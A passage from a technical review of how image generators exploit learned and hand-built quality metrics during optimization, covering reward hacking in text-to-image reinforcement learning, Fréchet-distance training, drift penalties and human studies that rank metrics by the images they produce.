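Many of these rewards build on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between generated images. ImageReward also predicts people's preferences, but it uses a different network. The aesthetic score uses an image's CLIP features to predict how attractive it is. Unlike the aesthetic score and other metrics that score only the image, the other rewards also take the prompt, so they can penalize a picture of a dog when the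 user asked for a cat.

### Three ways to use a reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring images more likely. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several images for one prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If four images score 21, 22, 22 and 23, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. A diffusion model can generate each image in a series of partly random denoising steps. The update makes steps that led to images with positive advantages more probable, and steps that led to images with negative advantages less probable. Scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02 would give the same advantages, so the update can be as strong for meaningless differences in score as for large ones.

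Backpropagation instead carries the reward's gradient back to the model's weights, as in training with a loss. This takes a lot of memory with a diffusion model because the gradient must pass back through the denoising steps. Ba and colleagues save memory by backpropagating through only the last two steps.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a hypothesis that backpropagation is more prone to reward hacking because it follows the gradient directly. But there was also plenty of reward hacking in the paper's own experiments with reinforcement learning.

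Both methods change the model's weights and so affect every image it produces afterward. Optimizing the starting noise, as ReNO does, affects only one image, so it must be repeated for each new one. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) report in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* that 500 steps took about ten minutes in their experiments.

### Hand-built rewards as a test case

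An early test of reinforcement learning for diffusion models used JPEG file size as the reward. Rewarding small files favors smooth pictures with plain backgrounds, while rewarding large ones favors dense detail, including noise. File size doesn't measure quality, but it needs no human ratings and makes it easy to check whether the training works.

Hwang and colleagues used an even simpler reward, the average of all pixel values. A blank white image gets the highest possible score, so optimization has to stop well short of the maximum to produce a useful image. They also penalized unusual starting noise, which helped the pictures in their examples become steadily lighter over 500 steps without an obvious loss of quality.

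A developer can work out in advance which images a hand-built metric scores highest, but may have to train a generator against a learned reward to find this out.

### Which rewards produced which artifacts

Hong and colleagues trained the text-to-image model Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different rewards. Janus-Pro builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, but the reinforcement learning works on the same principle.

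| Reward | What it measures | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid, oversaturated colors and less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt describes | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| ORM | Whether a language model that accepts images judges that the picture matches the prompt | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
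| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both | More balanced scores, but still oversaturated |

Every reward also led to structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had labeled as containing artifacts. The table shows how existing rewards scored them. Accuracy counts a tie as half right.

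| Reward or metric | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Clean image scored lower | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

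The object detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, so their scores did little to steer training away from the errors. MANIQA, one of the metrics in the NTIRE contests, did worse than guessing. A result that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so something that accompanied the artifacts, perhaps richer detail, probably raised its scores.

Hong and colleagues then built a detector called ArtifactReward. It asks an existing language model that accepts images whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and calculates

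score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. If they are 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.75. The researchers left the model's weights alone and improved the question. A program repeatedly collected the model's mistakes on about 200 labeled images, rewrote the instructions in response, and kept the versions that worked best. One final version directs attention to lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

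The detector's accuracy on the 202 pairs was 0.80. This may be too high, because the paper doesn't describe a separate set of test images.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training made the images more realistic according to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used as a judge. For the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered the realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, while training on both HPS and ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. The aesthetics score was lower with ArtifactReward than without it (0.58 against 0.65), which fits the less saturated colors.

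For the smaller version, HPS alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, and the detector raised it further to 0.58. So a reward that misses artifacts can still improve a weak generator. But only AI judges rated the trained models, and they may overlook some of the same flaws as the detector.

### Staying close to the original model

The standard protection is to penalize drift from the original model. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3. They trained it with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO, to maximize either PickScore or the accuracy of its lettering, as measured by a text-recognition program.

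| Training | PickScore | Lettering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a drift penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |

Without the penalty, both rewards rose, but human ratings provided direct evidence of reward hacking. Twelve expert raters found that training on PickScore lowered image quality compared with the original model, and that training on lettering lowered both quality and aesthetics.

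The penalty preserved only about an eighth of the gain in PickScore and two-thirds of the gain in lettering accuracy. Mao and colleagues say that a strong penalty limits the optimization and a weak one doesn't prevent hacking. Their evidence on the penalty comes from scores and sample images, and the experts didn't rate its results.

Noise optimization can be restrained differently, by penalizing starting noise that doesn't look random. The starting noise normally consists of independent random numbers from a bell curve, but an optimizer can turn it into something the model never encountered in training. Earlier methods penalized noise with the wrong overall size, but alternating values of +1 and −1 can pass that test because they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, just like real noise. Hwang and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the noise's frequencies, which should all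 be about equally strong.

One experiment used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of animals and maximized their aesthetic score. It evaluated the pictures with ImageReward and HPSv2, a later version of HPS, neither of which was used in the optimization.

| Starting noise | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimized | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.296 |
| No penalty, 100 steps | 6.39 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
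| No penalty, 500 steps | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 |
| New penalty, 100 steps | 6.61 | 0.88 | 0.296 |
| New penalty, 500 steps | 8.44 | 0.84 | 0.293 |

Without a penalty, the target aesthetic score rose by 2.1 points while both held-out scores fell, and the sample images had cartoon-like artifacts. The new penalty prevented most of the decline and allowed a higher aesthetic score. But after 500 steps, the held-out scores were close to their starting values, so they are not evidence that the extra 2.5 points made the pictures better.

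The choice of reward also mattered. When Hwang and colleagues maximized PickScore on other prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.48 to 0.52 and HPSv2 from 0.275 to 0.288, even without a penalty. With the new penalty, the two scores reached 0.59 and 0.303. These gains are encouraging, but no panel of viewers rated the results, and PickScore and HPSv2 may share errors because both are versions of CLIP trained on human choices.

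*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) changes only the coarse patterns in the starting noise, which influence the picture most, and keeps the fine ones fixed. Separating coarse from fine three times leaves one sixty-fourth of the numbers to search. The method tries many candidates, keeps the best, and samples new ones near them, so it doesn't need a gradient.

Ye and colleagues argue that this prevents reward hacking because gradient methods exploit fine patterns. That may help against patterned noise, but it protects less against oversaturated colors or simplified scenes, which a program can produce by changing only coarse patterns.

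### Fréchet distances as training targets

Some learned metrics score a whole collection of images instead of one at a time. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using features from Inception, an image classifier from 2015. Like NIQE, it summarizes each set of features by its averages μ and covariance Σ. The distance is

FD = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

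where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If a feature averages 2.0 in real images and 1.4 in generated ones, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37. Lower is better.

Developers had long used FID mainly for evaluation, because a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, too many to process in each training step. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) solved this by keeping running averages of the features over many steps and calculating gradients only for the latest 1,024 images.

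They also measured each generator with six networks, including Inception. For each network, they divided the generator's distance from the training photographs by the same distance for a separate set of real photographs. They then averaged the six ratios, so real photographs score 1. The table also lists the Inception Score, a common measure that rises when a classifier is confident about what each image shows and the set covers many categories. Its maximum here is 1,000, the number of categories.

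| Training target | FID | Inception Score | Average ratio, six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 1.00 |
| Original generator | 3.31 | 255 | 13.70 |
| Inception distance | 0.81 | 295 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP distance | 7.71 | 399 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE distances | 0.94 | 308 | 4.20 |
| Stress test on Inception-based scores | 2.09 | 660 | 50.66 |

Training on the Inception distance gave the generator a better FID than real photographs have, and Yang and colleagues judged that its images had improved. They also judged that training on newer networks such as SigLIP gave objects better structure, even though the FID was much worse.

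The stress test optimized Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. The Inception Score rose to almost three times that of real photographs, and FID was still better than the original generator's. But the pictures had unnatural colors and obvious artifacts, and the average ratio over six networks became almost four times as bad. The test shows how much these scores can diverge from image quality, but not how often they diverge that much in ordinary training.

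In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness under less extreme conditions. They left a generator unchanged and added a fixed noise pattern, designed only to lower FID, to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. When they trained another generator on the Inception distance, that distance improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the distance measured with CLIP worsened by 8.5%.

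### Combining rewards

Several rewards should be harder to exploit at once if each has different errors. Yang and colleagues found support for this by training generators on distances computed with three networks, SigLIP, Inception and MAE. They collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who preferred these generators' images to those from the original generators. People still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator, although the generated images had the better FID. The vote didn't compare training on three networks with training on one, so the evidence that combining them helped comes from other metrics.

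Simple weighted sums of rewards have done less well for text-to-image models. Hong and colleagues still found oversaturated colors and structural errors when they combined HPS with the object detector. When Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with lettering accuracy, lettering accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's score. They judged this result by scores and sample images.

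Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums fail partly because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Existing training losses subtract the weighted score from the same constant for every prompt. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so training keeps pushing every score upward, even when a prompt's images already score as high as natural images for that prompt can.

An alternative method sets separate targets for each prompt. A program generates 50 images and discards any image that another matches or beats on every reward and beats on at least one. Images that score (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) on two rewards would both stay, but one that scores (0.5, 0.5) would be discarded. Training then moves the model's scores toward those of the remaining images, which the model has already achieved.

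Combining in a reward that predicts human choices poorly can damage the images, so GPT-4o checks them at intervals for early signs of this. If it finds any, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. Of Ba and colleagues' four initial rewards, this process kept ICT and HP, which predicted human choices correctly about 88% of the time, and removed HPS (73%) and CLIP (60%). Training then continued with ICT and HP, and the program raised the targets as it found better images.

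Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method to the original model 76% of the time, to training on a weighted sum of all four rewards 80% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61% of the time. Training on one good reward therefore did better against the new method than training on a weighted sum that included weak ones, although people didn't compare those two directly. Even with the new method, only 17% of images improved on all four rewards, compared with about 14% for the best alternative.

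### Updating the reward against new outputs

If the reward is fixed, a generator can exploit the same errors in it throughout training. Mao and colleagues instead update PickScore whenever the average score of the generated images exceeds that of a set of high-quality reference images. They train the last two layers of PickScore's image network to distinguish the reference images from the generator's current outputs, much as a GAN trains its discriminator.

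The resulting generator had a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as ordinary Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but the experts preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. The update reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The experts still judged its image quality to be lower than the original model's, though they preferred the new aesthetics.

A reward based on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, worked better. Mao and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained a small classifier on its features to distinguish reference images from the model's outputs, using both whole images and small patches. The experts preferred the new model's aesthetics to the original's 72% of the time and also rated its quality higher. They preferred its quality to that of a model trained on PickScore in the ordinary way 93.5% of the time, even though the new model's PickScore was only 21.90.

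The references came from Qwen-Image, another generator, so part of the gain may come from imitating its style. But the experts also preferred the new method to ordinary supervised fine-tuning in more than 70% of comparisons, for both aesthetics and quality. These results are more promising than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that a stronger adversarial loss hardly changed the quality scores of super-resolved images.

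Gao and colleagues apply the same idea to Fréchet distances. They add a network that learns to increase the distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to reduce it. The network could increase the distance just by making its features larger, because doubling every feature quadruples the distance. To prevent this, they rescale the features so that those of real images always have the same averages and spread. In one experiment, FID was 0.79 with rescaling and 10.69 without it.

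For one large generator, the new method barely changed FID, from 0.77 to 0.73, but improved the average ratio over three held-out networks from 5.46 to 3.20. Adding the same extra network without updating it made the results worse, which suggests that the updating helped. The results on held-out networks are better evidence than FID, but Gao and colleagues judged the improvement from metrics and sample images, without a panel of viewers.

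### Early stopping

Stopping early works only if the score rises for a while before the damage begins. Ba and colleagues trained a diffusion model with CLIP as the only reward and tracked three others. ICT rose along with CLIP, while HPS and HP fell.

| Step | CLIP (target) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.4% | +0.3% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| 400 | +7.3% | +6.2% | −2.8% | −4.4% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half the gain in CLIP and avoided nearly all the drop in HPS and HP, but also given up most of the gain in ICT. None of the steps that Hwang and colleagues measured offered a similar compromise for noise optimization without a penalty. By step 100, ImageReward had already fallen by almost 90% of its total drop at step 500, while the aesthetic score had made less than a fifth of its eventual gain. With the penalty, the held-out scores were higher at step 100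 than at any later measurement, so that was the best place to stop.

In both cases, the only evidence for when to stop comes from other metrics, and no viewers compared images from different points in training. However, human ratings suggest that early stopping can't replace better rewards. People preferred images from Ba and colleagues' method even though the comparison used the best saved version of each competing model.

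### What learned features change

Learned rewards can measure things that sharpness and texture statistics miss, such as whether a picture shows the right objects or whether a body has too many limbs. For several learned rewards, people preferred the images a generator made after training against the reward to those it made before. Few hand-built metrics have been tested this way. Developers can also retrain a learned reward on a generator's latest mistakes, whereas with VMAF, engineers had to find the loophole and change the formula themselves.

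Even so, a fixed learned metric, like BRISQUE and NIQE, uses features that leave many changes to a picture unpenalized. The visible noise improved FID because of this gap in Inception's 2,048 features, just as other changes can improve a BRISQUE score because of gaps in its 36. More features don't guarantee that a metric measures the flaws people notice.

Learned metrics can also make the problem harder to anticipate. A developer can see from the formula for average brightness that maximizing it leads to a white image, but couldn't tell from MANIQA's design that it gives higher scores to images with artifacts.

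## Judging a metric by the images it produces

To find out which images a metric favors, a researcher can optimize images for it and ask people to judge the results. Researchers can rank several metrics by repeating this for each one from the same starting images. Unlike an ordinary rating study, this test includes images that appear only when someone optimizes for a metric.

### Images on which two metrics disagree

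An early version of the test compares two metrics at a time. Wang and Simoncelli (2004), in *Stimulus Synthesis for Efficient Evaluation and Refinement of Perceptual Image Quality Metrics*, proposed having a computer create the images that best differentiate the two, and their *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (2008) describes the full method. A program searches among images with the same score on metric B for the ones with the highest and lowest scores on metric A. If viewers can easily tell which of the two images looks better, B must be wrong, because it scores them equally. The program then swaps the metrics and repeats the search.

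They illustrate this with the contrast between a square and its darker background. In one model, perceived contrast depends on the difference in brightness, and in another, it depends on that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the search starts from a square of 40 on a background of 20.

| Image | Background | Square | Difference | Difference / background |
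|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Same difference, highest ratio | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Same difference, lowest ratio | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Same ratio, largest difference | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Same ratio, smallest difference | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

If viewers see much more contrast in the second image than in the third, the difference model is wrong. If they see the same contrast in both, the result is consistent with the ratio model.

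With only two brightness values to vary, a researcher could test many combinations, but photographs have far too many pixels for that. Even if each pixel had only two options, lighter or darker, a 30-pixel picture would have over a billion possible versions.

Wang and Simoncelli used the method to compare SSIM with mean squared error. They added noise at ten strengths to ten photographs and created two pairs of images from each of the 100 noisy images, one with equal squared error and one with equal SSIM. Five people, one of them an author, judged the 200 pairs. At low noise levels, they could not tell apart the images in either kind of pair. At higher levels, they could much more easily tell apart the images with equal squared error, which counts against squared error. The images with equal SSIM also differed visibly, but people often disagreed about which was better.

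The method can prove a metric wrong but can't fully validate one. A pair of images that clearly differs is a valid counterexample however the program found it. But the search follows gradients and may stop before it finds the worst case, so a pair that looks alike is weak evidence for the metric.

### How optimization exposed flaws in TMQI

A real scene can contain a far wider range of brightness than an ordinary screen can show. Tone mapping compresses that range, and the tone-mapped image quality index (TMQI) scores the result:

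TMQI = a × S^α + (1 − a) × N^β

S measures how well the picture preserves the scene's detail, and N measures how natural its overall brightness and contrast are. The constants a, α and β set how much each part counts.

In *High Dynamic Range Image Compression by Optimizing Tone Mapped Image Quality Index* (2015), Ma, Yeganeh and colleagues changed pictures step by step to raise this score, which revealed two flaws. Walls and skies filled with noise, because S treated almost every area of the original as having visible detail, even where the only variation was camera noise. N was also highest at the same average brightness (116 out of 255) and standard deviation (65) for every picture, so a night view of a clock building ended up with too much contrast.

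The researchers revised both parts. The new S compares local variation with local brightness, so that variation well below about 6% of the average doesn't count as visible. The new N estimates a suitable brightness and contrast for each scene. Its limits come from an experiment in which 25 people darkened and then brightened 60 photographs until they looked unnatural, and did the same with contrast. For a picture with an average brightness of 100, the fitted limits are about 60 and 154, so natural pictures don't all need to be near 116.

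Twenty-four people then rated pictures of 15 scenes from 0 to 10. The researchers had tone-mapped each scene with three existing methods and optimized each result separately for each version of the index. Optimizing the revised version, TMQI-II, improved the average rating for all three methods. Optimizing the original, TMQI, improved ratings less for the two simpler methods and lowered them for the best one, Reinhard's method. A developer who tested TMQI only on poor starting pictures would have concluded that optimizing it was safe.

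### Eleven full-reference metrics on four tasks

In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out that images made to show where two metrics differ may be highly unnatural and so matter little in practice. They instead trained networks for practical tasks and compared the output.

An initial screening of 17 metrics started from random noise or a compressed photograph. A program then changed this image to bring its score as close as possible to that of the original photograph. Every metric's score improved greatly. The program recovered the original with MS-SSIM, DISTS and two others, but with many of the rest, the final image looked worse than the compressed photograph it had started from. These metrics discard so much information that very different images can all get a nearly perfect score.

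Ding and colleagues kept eleven metrics and trained 44 networks, one per metric for each of denoising, deblurring, fourfold super-resolution and compression. They first trained every network to minimize the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel differences, and then trained it on its own metric. The comparison involved 25 people and 4,400 pairs of results, each shown beside the original image.

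For denoising, people preferred the networks trained on MS-SSIM and MAE. For the other three tasks, they preferred those trained on DISTS and LPIPS, which use neural-network features. Ding and colleagues suggest that MS-SSIM and MAE suit denoising because they favor smooth pictures, while the other tasks require a network to recreate lost texture.

For eight of the metrics, the table gives the rank correlation with viewers' ratings, which Ding and colleagues recalculated for color images, and the flaws they saw in the trained networks' output.

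| Metric | LIVE | TID2013 | Typical flaw after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.96 | 0.89 | Ripples around edges |
| FSIM | 0.97 | 0.85 | Ripples around edges |
| DISTS | 0.95 | 0.83 | Some noise left in smooth areas |
| GMSD | 0.95 | 0.82 | Ripples, wrong brightness |
| MS-SSIM | 0.93 | 0.82 | Blurred texture |
| MAD | 0.95 | 0.74 | White dots |
| LPIPS | 0.93 | 0.67 | Some noise left in smooth areas |
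| VIF | 0.96 | 0.65 | Too much contrast |

VSI has the highest correlation with human ratings on TID2013 and LPIPS has one of the lowest, but LPIPS was among the best training targets for three of the four tasks. Many of the eleven metrics did worse as targets than MAE, the simplest of them. MS-SSIM agrees with human ratings far better than MAE does, but its advantage over MAE as a target was not statistically significant in any task.

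The flaws in the images are consistent with the metrics' formulas. VSI, FSIM and GMSD depend heavily on how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, so a network can score well on them by producing ripples with gradients similar to the original image's. GMSD also measures how unevenly the damage is spread, so an image damaged severely but equally everywhere could get a perfect score. The excess contrast in images optimized for VIF comes from the same weakness that inflated VMAF scores.

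Most of the metrics were also poor at predicting which networks people preferred. On the three tasks other than denoising, the LPIPS and DISTS rankings of the networks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 with human preferences, while none of the other nine metrics exceeded 0.60 on any task.

### Searching a diffusion model's noise

Zhang and colleagues designed a similar comparison for no-reference metrics in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*. They started from the restrained objective described earlier, which minimizes a fidelity term minus λ times the metric's score. When they changed pixels to maximize LIQE, a learned metric built on CLIP, without the fidelity term, they badly distorted the picture's textures and colors. With the fidelity term and the best λ, the score rose but the picture looked no better, because the optimization had produced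 an adversarial image. Larger values of λ caused increasingly obvious artifacts.

They attribute this to the way such metrics learn. A metric trained on a limited set of rated photographs can learn to tell better ones from worse ones without learning which arrangements of pixels make a plausible photograph. A diffusion model has learned much more about plausible photographs, so Zhang and colleagues optimized its starting noise, as *ReNO* does, instead of the pixels:

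minimize D(h(z), initial image) − λ × q(h(z))

D is the fidelity term, q is the metric's score, z is the noise, and h is the whole denoising process that turns the noise into a picture.

The search has to begin with noise that reproduces the photograph to be improved. Finding this noise means running the denoising backward, which ordinary diffusion models can do only approximately. One denoising step has the form

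new x = a × x + b × ε(x)

where ε(x) is the network's estimate of the noise in x, and a and b are known constants. To recover x from the new x, a program would need ε(x), which depends on the x it is trying to find. A method called EDICT avoids this by processing two copies, x and y, in turn:

new x = a × x + b × ε(y)

new y = a × y + b × ε(new x)

To reverse the step, the program uses the new x to recover y from the second equation, then uses y to recover x from the first. The full method also mixes the two copies slightly to keep them close together.

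Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 with ControlNet, an added network that guides the output with the input photograph. Their fidelity term shrinks both images by a factor of 32, so for a 512-by-512-pixel picture it compares two 16-by-16 thumbnails. This preserves the overall colors and layout but hardly restricts fine detail. The diffusion model and ControlNet therefore provide most of the protection against fine artifacts.

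### How eight no-reference metrics ranked

Zhang and colleagues improved 500 ordinary photographs with each of eight metrics, none of which had been trained on those photographs. For each of the 28 pairs of metrics, they picked 20 photographs on which the two results differed most, while keeping the subjects varied. Twenty-five people each chose the better result in all 560 comparisons, making 14,000 choices in total.

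The table gives the scores calculated from these choices, along with each metric's rank correlation with viewers' ratings of the smartphone photographs in SPAQ.

| Metric | Score from people's choices | Correlation on SPAQ | Rank by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIQE | 1.220 | 0.881 | 1 |
| MUSIQ | 1.088 | 0.853 | 3 |
| UNIQUE | 0.870 | 0.838 | 4 |
| HyperIQA | 0.433 | 0.776 | 7 |
| DBCNN | 0.294 | 0.789 | 6 |
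| CLIPIQA+ | −0.812 | 0.855 | 2 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | −0.886 | 0.827 | 5 |
| NIQE | −2.218 | 0.706 | 8 |

A difference of one point means that people would prefer the higher-scoring metric's result 75% of the time. For other differences, the chance is

Φ(difference / (√2 × 1.0484))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. LIQE and NIQE differ by 3.438 points, which gives Φ(2.32), or about 99%. LIQE and MUSIQ differ by only 0.132 points, so people would prefer LIQE's result about 54% of the time. These percentages apply to photographs chosen because the results differed, so preferences on typical photographs would probably be weaker.

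The ranking by people's choices has a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking by SPAQ correlation. LIQE is first and NIQE last in both, but CLIPIQA+, a version of CLIP-IQA with learned prompts, falls from second to sixth, and HyperIQA rises from seventh to fourth. With only eight metrics, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.15 to 0.92, so the study can't establish how closely the two rankings agree in general.

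Zhang and colleagues suggest that some metrics predict ratings from shortcuts, features that happen to accompany quality in the rated photographs. A metric that does this can predict those ratings accurately and still mislead an optimizer. CLIPIQA+ may have a different problem, because optimizing for it made few visible changes. That was an advantage with photographs that already looked good, where optimizing for NIQE added distortions, but a disadvantage with poor ones.

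People compared the optimized images only with one another, not with the starting photographs, so the scores don't directly show which metrics improved a picture. The CLIPIQA+ results stayed close to the originals, so they can serve as a rough substitute for them. By the same formula, people would prefer LIQE's result to CLIPIQA+'s about 91% of the time, which suggests that optimizing LIQE improved the photographs. They would prefer CLIPIQA+'s result to NIQE's about 83% of the time, which suggests that optimizing NIQE often made photographs worse.

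NIQE was the only hand-built metric in the comparison, so its last place is weak evidence about other hand-built metrics. It is stronger evidence about NIQE, because optimizing for it damaged the images even with a diffusion model that favors realistic pictures.

UNIQUE came third, although it was the easiest of four metrics to manipulate in the earlier study of invisible pixel changes. A metric that is easy to manipulate when a program can change every pixel may still be a good guide when a diffusion model restricts the search.

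### Using the ranking to build a better metric

Zhang and colleagues used the results to design MS-LIQE, which keeps LIQE's network but also examines smaller copies of the image. They suspected that MUSIQ had succeeded because it examines images at several sizes. In a new comparison with 20 photographs per pair of metrics, people preferred MS-LIQE's results to LIQE's 76% of the time, to MUSIQ's 79% of the time and to UNIQUE's 83% of the time.

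They also used MS-LIQE to optimize images that other programs had already improved. This time, people compared the optimized images with the starting images.

| Task | Program that made the starting images | Preference for the further optimized image |
|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution (Real60 photographs) | PiSA-SR | 85.6% |
| Super-resolution (DPED photographs) | SeeSR | 79.6% |
| Face restoration | PiSA-SR | 88.0% |
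| Brightening dark photographs | ISP-UNet | 76.8% |

This is direct evidence that optimizing a no-reference metric can make pictures look better to people. But each row covers only ten photographs, again chosen partly because the two versions differed. The diffusion model may also explain much of the improvement, since the test didn't include the diffusion model with a weaker metric.

### A poor predictor that trained a better network

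In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the gap between prediction and optimization more systematically. They built six full-reference metrics that used the DISTS formula but took their features from different neural networks, including an untrained one with random weights. They then trained the super-resolution network SwinIR on each metric.

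The table shows the average quality of the results according to four no-reference metrics. In the last column, training also included a pixel-by-pixel loss and an adversarial loss.

| Source of the features | Metric alone | With pixel and adversarial losses |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| VGG-16 with random weights | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| Swin-T | 57.9 | 62.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 56.5 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
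| CLIP-ViT | 42.0 | 60.8 |

The metric with random weights agreed least with viewers' ratings on all four image sets used to test the metrics. As the only training target, however, it gave better results than ResNet-50 and CLIP-ViT. With the other two losses added, it came last, and the five trained metrics gave nearly equal results. The standard deviation across all six metrics fell from 5.9 to 1.6. When training includes an adversarial loss, comparing the resulting images may therefore be a poor way to judge which metric is the better target.

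No people rated these images, which is a serious weakness in a study of how metrics can be misleading. The four evaluation metrics also disagreed. When each training metric was combined with a pixel loss but no adversarial loss, LIQE scored the CLIP-ViT version highest of the six, while the other three evaluation metrics ranked it last or second to last. LIQE is built on CLIP, so it may overrate the same artifacts that CLIP-ViT does.

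### Separating a bad metric from a failed search

An optimized image can look bad because the metric is wrong or because the program didn't optimize it well. Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, found examples of the second problem when they trained the same restoration network on different losses. They traced some of the poor results to local minima, where training gets stuck because every small change makes the loss worse. Training that alternated between squared and absolute error could even reach a lower squared error than training on squared error alone.

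Comparing scores can help show whether a bad image comes from poor optimization or from a flaw in the metric. If another available image scores better on the same metric, the optimization failed. If the optimized image scores best but looks worse than another, the metric is wrong about that image. Ding and colleagues compared scores for their networks, and in 43 of 44 cases the network trained on a metric had the best average score on it. Poor optimization therefore doesn't explain most of the artifacts they saw.

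In *HoOPOE*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for holographic displays, which form images by shaping laser light. The light interferes with itself and leaves a grainy pattern called speckle. A program adjusts millions of pixels in the device that shapes the light to minimize a loss between the resulting image and a target picture.

One of the losses the researchers tried was CVVDP, a full-reference metric based on a detailed model of human vision. An image optimized for CVVDP scored over one point higher on it than another image that looked better. A one-point difference again means a 75% preference. The researchers considered whether the program was getting stuck in local minima. It settled on different solutions from different starting points, but these tended to have similarly good scores, so they concluded that the mismatch arose mainly because CVVDP systematically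 misjudges the quality of some images.

They then used CVVDP only to choose settings for their own loss, HoOPOE, which divides the error into four sizes of detail in each of three color channels and gives each of these 12 parts a weight. A program tried 1,300 settings, including different weights, computed holograms with each one, and scored the results with CVVDP. With only 12 weights to adjust, it had far fewer ways to reach images that CVVDP misjudges.

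Twelve people made 4,362 comparisons of simulated holograms on an ordinary screen. The researchers excluded one participant as an outlier, and the rest preferred HoOPOE to the next-best loss 68% of the time on average. People had helped choose the full version's weights for changes over time, but a version with only the 12 weights tuned by CVVDP still did better than the same error measure without those weights. The study supports using CVVDP to choose among a limited set of losses, but its evidence that CVVDP fails as a direct loss is weaker, because the researchers judged those images themselves.

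### How much the ranking depends on the setup

The main objection to judging metrics by the images they produce is that the ranking also depends on the optimizer, the fidelity term and the generative model. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this objection. Their results became overly smooth and cartoonlike when they removed ControlNet from their diffusion model, and the colors drifted when they removed the fidelity term. They say their ranking applies only within their framework.

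Results also differ across setups and tasks. In Kashkarov and colleagues' video super-resolution test, PaQ-2-PiQ added no artificial patterns and HyperIQA blurred the picture, but people preferred HyperIQA's results in the diffusion comparison. If optimizing for a metric changes images little, the metric can do well when the main danger is artifacts and badly when the starting photographs need repair. MS-SSIM was the best of 12 metrics for computing single-color holograms in an earlier study cited by Chen and colleagues, but it had no significant advantage over MAE in any of the four tasks that Ding and colleagues tested.

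This dependence is partly an advantage for a developer who has already chosen a generator, because a comparison that uses the same generator, fidelity term and training method measures what the developer needs to know. The ranking becomes misleading when someone applies it to a different setup. A diffusion model can hide a metric's faults by making bad images hard to reach, and those faults may reappear in a less restricted generator.

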